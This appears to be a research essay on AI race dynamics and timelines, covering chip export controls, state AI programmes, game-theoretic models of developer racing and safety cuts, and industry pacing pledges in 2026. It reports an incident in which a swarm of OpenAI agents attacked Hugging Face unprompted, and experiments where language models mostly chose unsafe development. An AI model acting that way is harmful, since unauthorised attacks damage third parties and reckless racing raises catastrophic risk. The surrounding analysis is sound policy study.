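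The same formula gives a rough estimate of what stricter controls could do. Stopping smuggling alone would have a fairly small effect, since China would still have about two-thirds as much compute and the lag would grow from nine months to eleven. If China could use only its own chips, and they provided a hundredth of American compute, the lag would be about two years. A lag that long would require cutting off legal sales and foreign data centres too, and keeping them cut off for years while the existing chips became outdated.

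American policy on China's access to AI chips is currently tightening in some ways and loosening in others. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports a rule of 16 November meant to stop Chinese companies from training advanced models on American chips in other countries. Sellers must check who owns and controls their customers, and sales to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries now need new licences. But The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that the official in charge of export controls had been pressing staff to speed up approval of sales of the H200, a stronger version of the H100.

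Officials' beliefs about timelines can affect chip export controls. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* argues that strict controls make less sense if the most valuable progress will come from useful applications rather than ever larger models. A government that expects transformative AI to come late may therefore sell China more chips, which would make China more likely to be in a strong position when transformative AI arrives. Controls also give Chinese companies a reason to develop their own chips, and the companies have more time to succeed if timelines are long.

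### Whether the chip gap will close

Epoch AI thinks Huawei may eventually catch up but is unlikely to do so by 2030. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* forecasts that the gap will widen in the near term. It estimates that the total computing power of the chips Huawei makes will fall from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2% in 2027, even if Huawei makes five times as many chips.

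The analyst firm Futurum is more optimistic about China. It says in *Escape Velocity* that Chinese high-bandwidth memory is only one generation behind, and that the industry's next change of generation, in 2028, gives China a chance to catch up. Epoch AI puts the lag at two generations but also expects China's memory shortage to ease. It estimates that Nvidia's supply of usable memory will be 73 times Huawei's domestic supply in 2026 and 11 times in 2028.

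Epoch AI and Futurum disagree more about how much this will help. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in computing power per unit of memory to grow from about threefold to ninefold over the same two years. Multiplying this advantage by the gap in memory gives a total advantage of about 200-fold in 2026 and 100-fold in 2028. At that rate, China would need well over a decade to catch up using only its own memory. The rate could change a great deal, but 2028 seems too early for China to catch up in total computing power.

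The gap between Western and Chinese chips has not followed a steady trend either. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* found that the best Western chip's advantage had shrunk from about tenfold in 2018 to threefold. Epoch AI's newer comparison puts it at almost sevenfold in 2026 and about 17-fold in 2027. The newer figures measure performance in lower-precision arithmetic, which favours Nvidia's latest designs, so they exaggerate the reversal. Even so, a forecaster extending the earlier trend would have expected China to be much closer by now.

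Huawei hopes to get around its lithography problem by stacking layers of processor circuits. It aims to pack transistors as densely by 2031 as a far more advanced factory could in a single layer. China is strong in assembling chips, and export controls do not cover much of the equipment needed for a first two-layer design. But Huawei plans to use the technique in its AI chips only from 2030, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia to stack more advanced circuits two years earlier.

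Software is another obstacle, though China could overcome it sooner. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's chips but had to return to Nvidia's, even after Huawei sent engineers to help. But Brookings describes Z.ai's GLM-5 as relying entirely on Chinese chips. As Chinese companies train more models on Huawei's hardware, they will find its faults and help fix them, just as American companies have long done for Nvidia.

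Spending also favours the United States. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* reports that Alibaba planned to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. That is about 37 times as much per year, though Alibaba is only one of several large Chinese companies.

China's main industrial advantage is electricity. The country generates more than twice as much as the United States and can build power stations quickly. This capacity doesn't help much while China lacks chips, although cheap power makes it easier to run large numbers of inefficient ones. If Chinese factories could produce enough chips, electricity and construction might become the main limits on AI, and the United States could lose its lead even with better chips. This possibility is the strongest support for Taylor and MacAskill's view.

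Anthropic thinks the outcome could be settled much sooner. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Tightened Export Controls Could Keep US Ahead in AI by 2028* describes the company's two scenarios for 2028. In one, tighter export controls preserve the American lead. In the other, Chinese companies catch up and may pull ahead. Anthropic competes with those companies, so it has a commercial interest in the controls as well as a security argument for them.

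### Ten years or thirty

These dates help to judge the view expressed in the 2023 forum exchange that China matters much more over a thirty-year delay than a ten-year one. Another participant agreed and added that American companies were several years ahead of China but much closer to each other, so a race between companies was the more urgent worry.

"Several years" was too high an estimate of China's lag in models, but it is about right for chips, which are the main reason to expect China's position to improve slowly. If transformative AI arrives ten years after 2023, in 2033, it will come before either of the lithography dates that Low and colleagues propose. If it takes thirty years, it will come in 2053, long after both. If their forecast is roughly right, China's prospects will change most around 2040, and a delay in transformative AI from 2028 to 2033 would affect them fairly little.

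MacAskill's 20% chance that China wins the race in the 2035 scenario therefore can't depend mainly on EUV machines. China would have to get ahead using older machines with better chip assembly, imported chips, or better algorithms, unless American developers had setbacks. These possibilities could plausibly add up to 20%. Taylor's 30% chance of a decisive Chinese advantage by then seems high to me, since China would need to overtake the United States and then open up a large lead. The 2045 estimates are harder to criticize, because little evidence about today's chip industry applies that far ahead.

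If transformative AI arrives early, an American company is more likely to build it first. But a long slowdown would still need Chinese cooperation, because four of the nine companies within about a year of the frontier are already Chinese.

### What governments have paid for so far

Almost no one outside the United States and China trains models near the frontier. Poleg finds in *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* that the two countries account for nearly all the frontier training compute in Epoch AI's database. Other governments would be newcomers, and several have announced programmes to develop AI at home.

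| Government | Programme | What the state does | Main aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Seven "gigafactories", or large AI computing centres, for about €30 billion | Helps fund computing centres for European developers | Independence, with some hope of reaching the frontier |
| South Korea | 530 billion won (about $380 million) for five teams, announced in August 2025 | Funds companies and drops the weaker teams | Domestic models at least 95% as good as the best foreign ones |
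| India | 10,372 crore rupees (about $1.25 billion) over five years, approved in March 2024 | Subsidises compute and supports selected start-ups | Independence and models for Indian languages |
| United Arab Emirates | Falcon 180B, a model that a state research institute released in September 2023 | Builds its own models, and hosts and invests in foreign companies | Independence and a share of the frontier companies' growth |
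| United States | Defence contracts worth up to $200 million each for Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, July 2025 | Buys from existing companies | Military and security uses |

Most of these governments fund companies or buy from them. This can add developers, but the sums are small compared with what frontier developers spend. Xinhua reported in November 2026 that the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, had set out the plan for seven gigafactories and said that Europe needed at least €500 billion for technological sovereignty more broadly. At Epoch AI's price for a one-gigawatt data centre, the plan's €30 billion would pay for slightly less than one. OpenAI planned to spend more than €30 billion on compute in 2026.

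India's programme is smaller still. In April 2025 the government chose the start-up Sarvam to build a national language model and offered it 4,096 H100 chips for six months. By the end of that year, OpenAI was using the equivalent of more than 400 times as many. With that support, Sarvam could build a useful model for Indian languages, but not one that could compete with the most capable models.

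South Korea comes closest to aiming at the frontier, because it measures its teams against the best foreign models. But a model that is "95% as good" on a test can still be much worse at harder work, and matching last year's leaders would meet the needs of most Korean businesses and ministries. The government also planned to reduce the five teams to about two by 2027. A national programme can therefore add one or two developers to the world's total while reducing the number at home.

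The United Arab Emirates built its own model, Falcon 180B, with roughly a fifth of the training compute of GPT-4, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. Later Emirati models fell further behind. In May 2025 the Emirates agreed to host a one-gigawatt data centre for OpenAI, with American chips. The deal gives the country more computing power and some influence, but the developer is still an American company.

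The United States has also started a public research programme. In November 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of Energy to begin the Genesis Mission, which combines the national laboratories' computers and scientific data to train AI for research. The mission aims at discoveries in fields such as energy and materials, so it doesn't compete directly with OpenAI or Anthropic, but the government could later use the mission's staff and machines for a larger project.

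### How long a new state project would need

A government with enough money and access to American chips could probably reach the frontier three to five years after deciding to try. xAI did it in less than two years, but Musk could spend billions without asking a legislature and could hire from rivals at any salary. A government would need perhaps a year or more to approve the money and choose who runs the project. A large data centre takes about two years to build, and the project would then have to train several models before one could compete.

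A government might be worse at research than a company. In an older forum discussion, one participant expected government projects to become more important because resources would become the main limit on building AI, as they are for building a dam. The other replied that governments are good at carrying out one large plan but bad at trying many ideas quickly and keeping the ones that work.

The cost of frontier training since then supports the first participant's view. But developers use far more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which suggests that they still need to try many ideas. A state project could avoid some of this trial and error by hiring an experienced company to run its research.

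No government in the table has committed enough money to reach the frontier. Even if one did so in 2027, it would be unlikely to have a leading model before 2030 or 2032. If transformative AI comes within about four years, state projects are unlikely to add to the number of frontier developers. They could add to it if transformative AI takes five to ten years and some government soon decides to spend far more than any has so far. A state that also wanted to make its own advanced chips would need much longer. China has heavily subsidized its chip industry for years and may not have a full supply chain before the late 2030s.

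### Governments that merge or take over companies

A state could take over a company already at the frontier instead of building its own AI. This could happen within months, and it could reduce the number of developers. In December 1917 President Wilson took control of the American railways, and the government ran competing companies as a single system until March 1920.

Proposals for a national AI project don't always involve merging companies. In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. It proposed to fund the programme through long contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. These contracts would strengthen several developers without combining them, and could help a company that would otherwise have dropped out.

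The AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, imagines mergers in both China and the United States. China combines its companies' research because it has too few chips to divide among them. In one of the two endings, the American government shuts down the AGI projects of companies behind the leader and has those companies sell most of their computing power to the leader, whose share of the world's AI compute rises from 20% to 50%. The scenario is fictional, but it shows why a government that fears losing a race might prefer one large project to several smaller ones.

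The five large American developers together used 3.5 times as much compute as OpenAI alone, according to the earlier estimates. If they merged, the joint project would reach the target about seven months before OpenAI could alone, at the growth rate in the worked example. The merger would reduce the number of American developers from five to one and leave foreign followers seven months further behind. In practice the gain would be smaller, because the project would still have to serve the companies' customers and might take a year to combine their staff and software.

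Taylor and MacAskill think government control becomes more likely as timelines lengthen. They also expect people who work on AI safety to have less influence over a government project than over today's companies, even after allowing for the time to build political connections. More time lets governments understand the technology and develop the staff to run it, but what a government sees AI do may matter more than the date. A model that could disable a country's power grid would give the government a strong reason to take control of its developer, whether the model appeared in 2028 or 2040. Early transformative AI may therefore come from well-known companies under the control of a government that no one had counted as a developer.

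## Whether more developers make a race more dangerous

In the argument for early AI, fewer developers are safer because fewer have to agree. Economists have mostly studied races in which developers make no agreement and each does what is best for itself. In most of their models, extra developers make the race more dangerous. How much more depends on how close the leaders are, how much the winner gains, and what rivals can see of each other's work.

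### Cutting safety to finish first

The best-known model is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013 report; 2016 journal article). Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is equally likely to be any value between 0 and µ, and each team chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds its AI first, and that AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A less capable team can therefore win by taking more risk, especially if µ is small, because the teams then differ little in capability.

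Enmity, e, is how much a team minds a rival succeeding. It is 0 if the team doesn't mind, and 1 if the team thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, even its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing to a rival. The cost is that its AI is now more dangerous by ε if it would have won anyway, which has a probability of 1/n when there are n teams. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the cost, which gives s = µ/(en). The probability of disaster is then

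1 − µ/(en)

or zero if µ is at least en. Extra teams increase the danger because each one is less likely to win, so it gives less weight to how dangerous its own AI would be.

If every team knows every team's capability, the most capable team always wins. It chooses a safety level of s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead over the second team. With e at 1 and a lead of 0.2, the probability of disaster is 80% whether the leader has one rival or nine. Extra teams add danger only because one of them might be close behind the leader. With n teams, the average lead is µ/(n + 1), which falls from µ/4 with three teams to µ/11 with ten.

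The formulas give these probabilities of disaster when e is 1:

| Teams | No information, µ = 1 | Full information, µ = 1 | No information, µ = 4 | Full information, µ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% | 0% | 23% |
| 3 | 67% | 75% | 0% | 32% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% | 20% | 45% |
| 10 | 90% | 91% | 60% | 65% |

Going from three teams to ten increases the danger a lot when µ is 4, and less when µ is 1, because three teams are already dangerous in that case. But the model gives every new team the same chance of being the best as existing teams, while real newcomers usually start far behind. A tenth developer that is two years behind the leader doesn't reduce the leader's lead over the second, so with full information it would add no danger. The assumption of equal chances is the model's main weakness as evidence about timelines.

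Extra teams can make the race safer if each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With e at 0.5 and µ at 5, the probability of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five. When µ is 1, it rises instead, from 56% to 72%.

More information about capabilities usually increases the danger. With two teams, full enmity and µ at 4, the probability of disaster is zero if the teams know neither capability, 8% if each knows only its own, and 23% if each knows both. The exception is when µ and enmity are both low. If both are 0.5, the probability falls from 78% to 67% when each team knows its rival's capability as well as its own, though it is lowest, at 50%, when they know neither.

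### Why each company ignores part of the risk

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) applies a more detailed model to today's leading AI companies. The model covers a takeoff that starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. Gan fixes the safety share at 5%, and each company chooses how much to devote to capability research. A catastrophe caused by any company's AI destroys the value of every company. Otherwise, one company wins a commercial prize, and companies that arrive earlier are more likely to win it.

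Slower research leaves more time to learn how to make AI safe. Gan measures this with the "value of a month", which is how much one more month of delay reduces the total danger. That value falls as companies slow down, and each company stops slowing when the next month is no longer worth the cost. Under a common rule that sets the same research share for everyone, that point comes when the value of a month falls to r, the monthly discount rate. A racing company stops much sooner, when the value of a month is still

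Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here N is the number of companies, κ is how much a month's head start improves a company's odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. The first term is larger than r because each company counts only the danger to itself, which is 1/N of the danger its speed creates for the industry, but keeps the full benefit of arriving sooner. The second term is the gain from taking the prize away from N − 1 rivals.

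Gan sets N at 3, r at 0.25%, κ at 7.5% and π at a half. With these values, a racing company accepts another month of delay only if the delay reduces the total danger by at least 8.3%, which is 33 times the reduction required under a common rule. The three companies finish takeoff in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe if they race, and in 69 months with about a 6% chance if they follow the common rule.

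The 75% is an assumption that Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, along with the 18 months and the three companies. Gan also assumed that racing companies spend half their compute on capability research, and chose κ to produce that behaviour. The model therefore can't show that companies will race this hard, or that racing is this dangerous. It is more useful for comparing the effects different changes would have if both were true. When Gan assumes a 25% risk from racing instead, the common rule reduces it to 3.8%.

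The common rule would also nearly stop capability research, since companies would spend only 0.06% of their compute on it. If the rule could delay the end of takeoff by at most a year, the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 47%.

### Adding a company compared with changing the prize

Gan's results allow a direct comparison between the number of companies and the strength of their incentives.

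| Change to the three-company race | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two companies | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five companies | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| A head start helps half as much | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| A head start helps twice as much | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

Removing one of the three companies greatly reduces the risk, but making a head start half as useful reduces it slightly more. Halving the prize's share of the industry's value has the same effect as halving the usefulness of a head start, because κ and π affect the risk only through their product. In practice, a head start would help less if customers could easily switch to a better model released later.

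Adding companies soon stops increasing the risk. Four companies already spend the maximum of 95% on capability research, since safety takes the other 5%. Ten companies would have even stronger reasons to race, but they couldn't spend a larger share on it, so the risk would stay at 81%.

These figures assume that the total danger at a given speed doesn't depend on the number of companies, and that each company is responsible for an equal share. Gan also considers the case where each new company adds its own danger. Beyond three companies, the prize becomes a smaller part of what the industry has to lose, so each company has less reason to race. With five companies, each accepts a month of delay if it reduces the danger by 7.5%, compared with 8.3% for three. But the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, up to five companies, because a catastrophe could start in more places. If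 the same formula holds for ten companies, each would spend only slightly more on research than in the two-company race above, but the combined risk would be over 90%.

Which version is more realistic depends on what would cause a catastrophe. If all the companies use similar methods and those methods turn out to be unsafe, a tenth company adds little to the danger from the other nine. If the cause is one company's carelessness, such as failing to secure or monitor its own systems, every extra company adds another chance of catastrophe. Both causes are plausible, so the effect of going from three companies to ten is probably somewhere between the two results.

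The number of companies also affects whether one company's restraint spreads. In Gan's model, if one company slows down slightly, its rivals slow down too only if

prize ÷ each company's other value > N(N − 2)

With two companies, this is always true. With three, the prize has to be worth more than three times each company's other value, and with ten, more than eighty times. If the prize is smaller, the rivals speed up. Larger acts of restraint can have different effects. If one of three companies almost stops its capability research, the other two reduce theirs from 50% to 35% of compute, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. A common rule holding all three companies to the first company's level would reduce the risk about four times as much.

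Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that more companies make the race faster and riskier. In their model, companies share a fixed amount of resources, and each divides its part between speed and safety. With more companies, more of the total goes to speed. Above a certain number, companies keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. In an account from UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda explained that a catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it took part, so it might as well take part and hope to win.

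Their model also implies that a few well-funded companies can be safer than a few poor ones. When there are fewer companies than the critical number, giving each one more resources still brings AGI sooner, but it reduces the risk of disaster because companies spend some of those resources on safety. When there are more companies than that, it increases the risk.

The assumption most open to question is that developers share a fixed pool of resources. xAI and DeepSeek brought new money into the industry instead of taking it from existing developers. Gan's model, in which each company has its own compute, fits these newcomers better. But the supply of advanced chips is limited each year, so in the short term a new developer leaves fewer for the others.

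### Sharing research, and auditing safety

Gan finds one way to end the race without limiting anyone's speed. If every company published all its capability research immediately, none could get ahead, so speeding up would no longer improve a company's chance of winning the prize. Each company's research would also advance everyone's AI equally, so each would take into account all the danger it added. Each would then choose the same slow pace as under the common rule.

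This requires much more than releasing model weights a few months after a model is finished. Any delay in publishing gives a company a head start, and any research it keeps private gives it a reason to race again. A company outside the arrangement could also use everyone else's findings and keep its own secret. In Gan's model, companies race because arriving first helps them win the prize and because each doesn't count all the danger from its own research. Full openness works because it removes both causes. With both present, companies devote 50% of their compute to capability research. With only the first, they would devote 3.1%, and with only the second, 0.33%.

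Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments to safety controls and audits that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, since it doesn't limit speed and each company gains as much from speeding up as it did before.

The accord could still make the race safer if the audits led companies to do more safety work. When Gan raises every company's safety share from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54%, even though the companies also increase their capability research to use all their remaining compute. Removing one of the three companies gives almost the same reduction. Combining the higher safety share with a common rule on speed would lower the risk to 4.1%. But the accord doesn't require companies to spend five times as much of their compute on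 safety, so this is an optimistic estimate of what audits might achieve.

### When companies can respond to each other

The companies in Gan's model choose one fixed research share for the whole takeoff, but real companies can change their plans when a rival speeds up or slows down. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study two companies that can adjust their speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a constant rate, g, below the companies' maximum speed of 1. When the more capable company gets ahead of safety knowledge, both companies risk a disaster that would end their profits. A company races if it always goes at full speed, and paces if it holds back so that its AI doesn't get ahead of safety knowledge.

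A company's profits grow at rate α as its own AI improves and shrink at rate β as its rival's improves. The result depends on the hazard, λ, which measures how dangerous racing is:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the companies race and can't keep up pacing.
- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, they can settle into either racing or pacing.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, they can settle into pacing, but constant racing is no longer stable.

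When both companies race instead of pacing, their capabilities grow faster by 1 − g, so their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). If the hazard is smaller than this gain, both prefer to race. A company that slows down alone loses more, (1 − g)α, because its rival keeps advancing. If the hazard is between these two amounts, both companies would be better off pacing, but neither gains by slowing down alone. This range is (1 − g)β wide, so the more a rival's progress hurts a company, the more easily the two can get stuck in a race that neither wants.

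In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, so the middle range runs from 0.5 to 1. At a hazard of 0.9, a leader that slows down until its rival catches up and then resumes racing earns only about 1.5% less than if it raced throughout. That loss is enough to keep the leader racing if it expects its rival never to slow down. If it expects its rival to slow down too once they are level, it does better by pacing.

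Pacing is easier to maintain when safety research progresses faster and when companies are more willing to wait for profits. But if AI is already far ahead of safety knowledge, the companies may race even at a level of hazard that would otherwise lead them to pace. They would have to stop for so long to let safety catch up that the lost growth and the danger from their existing AI would be worse for them than continuing.

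Because the model has only two companies, it gives no direct evidence about the effect of adding more. It also assumes that both companies know how dangerous racing is. If one company thinks the hazard is 0.3 and the other thinks it is 0.9, the first will prefer racing even though the second would pace if the first did.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches almost the opposite conclusion about danger. Tan also models two rivals, but the first to deploy AGI gains nearly everything and the second gains nearly nothing. A company deciding whether to deploy compares going first with letting its rival go first. If the AI goes wrong, both companies suffer the same loss whoever deployed it, so even the prospect of a much worse catastrophe wouldn't persuade either company to wait.

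The two models differ in what a company expects to happen if it holds back. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that stops reduces the danger immediately, and its rival may stop as well after catching up. In Tan's, the rival deploys anyway, so waiting achieves nothing. Tan acknowledges that cooperation can be stable in a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon if the possible disaster is bad enough. That model covers the period before a race has started.

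The weakest part of Tan's argument is the assumption that coming second is worth almost nothing. AI companies that have come second so far have still earned billions, though that might change if the first transformative AI gave its owner a lasting advantage. Following the same logic, Tan suggests that companies could share the prize, or that the law could make any company that deploys an unsafe system pay heavily for the harm.

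### Whether it helps to see what rivals are doing

Armstrong and colleagues found that information about rivals usually makes a race more dangerous, but Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden progress makes it harder to slow down. In their extended model, a company can develop a system internally before releasing it, and its rival sees nothing until the release. If this delay lasts L, a company that secretly speeds up during it gains a lead of (1 − g)L before the rival can react, so a longer delay increases the gain from cheating.

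In the middle range of hazards, pacing may therefore last only if the delay is short enough. With the numbers from the example above and a constant hazard, their formula implies that reducing the hazard from 0.9 to 0.6 cuts the longest tolerable delay to about a seventh of its length. Companies have less to fear from a race when AI is only moderately dangerous, so keeping them from racing could then require much closer monitoring than if it were very dangerous. Delays can currently be substantial, such as the estimated four months for Anthropic's Mythos model.

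The two findings are compatible because developers can respond to the information differently in each model. The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose their level of safety once. If a leader learns that a rival is close behind, it can stay ahead only by cutting safety. Fudenberg and Koh's companies can keep watching each other and change their speed later. Each can slow down on the understanding that it will race again if the other cheats, and this threat works better if cheating is easy to see.

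Publishing test scores could therefore make a race worse if companies can respond only by going faster, but it could support restraint if companies have already started pacing and want to check that others are still doing so. To allow such checks, Fudenberg and Koh suggest giving outside evaluators access to models before release. This is much less demanding than Gan's proposal, because evaluators could report how capable a model is without revealing how the company built it.

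### Experiments with people and language models

There is little experimental evidence for any of this. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play a simple race. In each round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and earned more money immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player who was ahead won a prize, but might then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose with the share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

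Both preregistered predictions failed. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% chose unsafe development about as often as those facing 60%, and players' willingness to take risks, measured separately, didn't predict their choices. The finding in the title comes from a later, exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 people in 172 pairs.

The clearest result in that analysis was that people copied their opponents. For a player who was level and had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just played unsafe (coefficient 0.607, p = 0.002). That would raise a 50% chance of an unsafe choice to about 65%.

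The effect of falling behind was smaller and less certain. When both players had just played safe, each step behind multiplied the odds of an unsafe choice by about 1.3 (a coefficient of −0.296 for each step ahead, p = 0.048), which would raise a 50% chance to about 57%. The effect was not statistically significant without an adjustment for the player's first move (p = 0.113). It also seems to have reversed among players who had just played unsafe against a safe opponent. These players were slightly more likely to play unsafe again if they were ahead.

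Copying fits Fudenberg and Koh's account, in which a company's actions depend on what it expects its rival to do. But a setback in this experiment hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so the players faced no shared catastrophe, and no player had more than one rival.

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) ran a version of the race with three, four or five companies, each controlled by a language model. They report 180 races and 6,120 decisions by two small OpenAI models.

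| Model | Unsafe choices with 3 companies | With 4 | With 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16.2% | 26.8% | 21.9% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 83.7% | 87.0% | 84.0% |

Neither model became steadily more reckless as the number of companies grew, and the difference between the models was far larger than any difference between group sizes. Pham and colleagues warn that they can't isolate the effect of the number of companies, because adding a company also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions.

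GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development more often when it was last (33% of the time) than when it was leading or tied for the lead (20%). For GPT-5.4-nano, the figures were 87% and 84%. When the researchers told GPT-5-nano to act as a more risk-tolerant executive, the pattern reversed and the leaders took more risks. This might be because unsafe choices had put them in the lead.

The models may not have understood the game well either. In a separate test, a different small model recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the current state of the race only 37% of the time. These results are very weak evidence about how companies would behave, and they neither confirm nor refute the formal models on the effect of the number of developers.

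### What the models imply for early and late AI

If transformative AI comes early, few companies will have had time to join the race, but the race may be very close. Google DeepMind had about nine-tenths of OpenAI's compute in late 2025, and the top of the rankings has changed often. In the full-information version of the model in *Racing to the Precipice*, one rival close behind is enough to make the leader give up most of its safety. Adding seven weaker companies to a field of three would not change how much safety the leader gives up.

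As the earlier worked example showed, if the leader's budget grows faster than its rivals' budgets, its advantage has more time to grow when transformative AI arrives later. In that case, short timelines mean fewer developers but a closer race. If the rivals' budgets grow faster than the leader's, a later arrival means more developers and a closer race, which strengthens the argument for early AI.

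The models give some support to the third step of that argument, that larger groups find it harder to agree. In Gan's model, one company's small slowdown spreads much more easily among two or three companies than among ten. But Fudenberg and Koh's result suggests that if AI arrives early, before safety research has made much progress, even two companies that can see each other clearly may be too far ahead of safety knowledge for either to want to stop.

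Gan's figures give a rough comparison of these effects. Suppose a later date means ten companies instead of three, but also gives researchers time to find better ways to make AI safe. If safety research became a quarter more productive, the chance of catastrophe in a three-company race would fall from 75% to 66%. That nine-point drop outweighs the six points that the seven extra companies would add if all the companies share a fixed total danger. But if each company brings its own danger, the extra companies would add more than fifteen points, and safety research would have to improve considerably more to offset this.

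## Whether today's leading companies can agree to slow down

The argument for early AI assumes that a few leading companies can agree to slow down more easily than a larger group could. This assumption was tested in the second half of 2026, when the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all called for or backed slower development. Several companies signed agreements on audits and information sharing, but none of those agreements limits how fast anyone develops AI.

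### The calls for a slower pace

Employees made the first move on 28 July, when 1,134 people working at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, they asked the US government to support international work on technical and governance methods for controlling the pace of automated AI development. The letter had 1,386 signatures by mid-September. Fortune (2026) lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories.

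The signatories wanted the ability to slow down later. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they did not call for a stop or a pause. OpenAI's statement, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the companies as increasingly agreeing that a slowdown might be necessary, but unable to risk slowing down alone.

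*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 12 September 2026) argued that companies had to slow down now, for two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, without being asked to. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm that behaved no better could take over the entire internet.

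Amodei had seen little point in a pause in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He now thought that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. By pacing he meant giving companies enough time to make their models safe, with outsiders confirming that they had done so, and not a halt to training. His plan had three steps:

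1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, so that they can check its safety practices and training methods. Anthropic committed itself to this step immediately, whatever its rivals did.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

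Berkowitz (2026) writes in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk quickly agreed with Anthropic's Dario Amodei, and that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, voiced support. But a chief executive who sincerely wants everyone to slow down may still wait for somebody else to start. Even Anthropic did not immediately commit to slowing down, though it did commit to letting evaluators in.

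Two months later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reported that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. He also outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to keep AI from completely taking over its own improvement, and broader pacing of the frontier. He still rejected a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

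### What the companies have signed

On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan, the accord has four layers. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity, sets up an internal team to make sure these controls work, and appoints an independent outside auditor and an independent board committee to oversee the results. The companies agreed to have the teams and auditors in place by 31 December, according to Reuters (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026). Minimum standards for the internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

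The accord is voluntary and has no penalties. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. Six countries signed it, including France and Canada, and so did ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026), the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

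*Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December, describes how each company, while testing unreleased models, separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government first and are keeping their methods secret. Both also brought forward their own switch to newer encryption standards.

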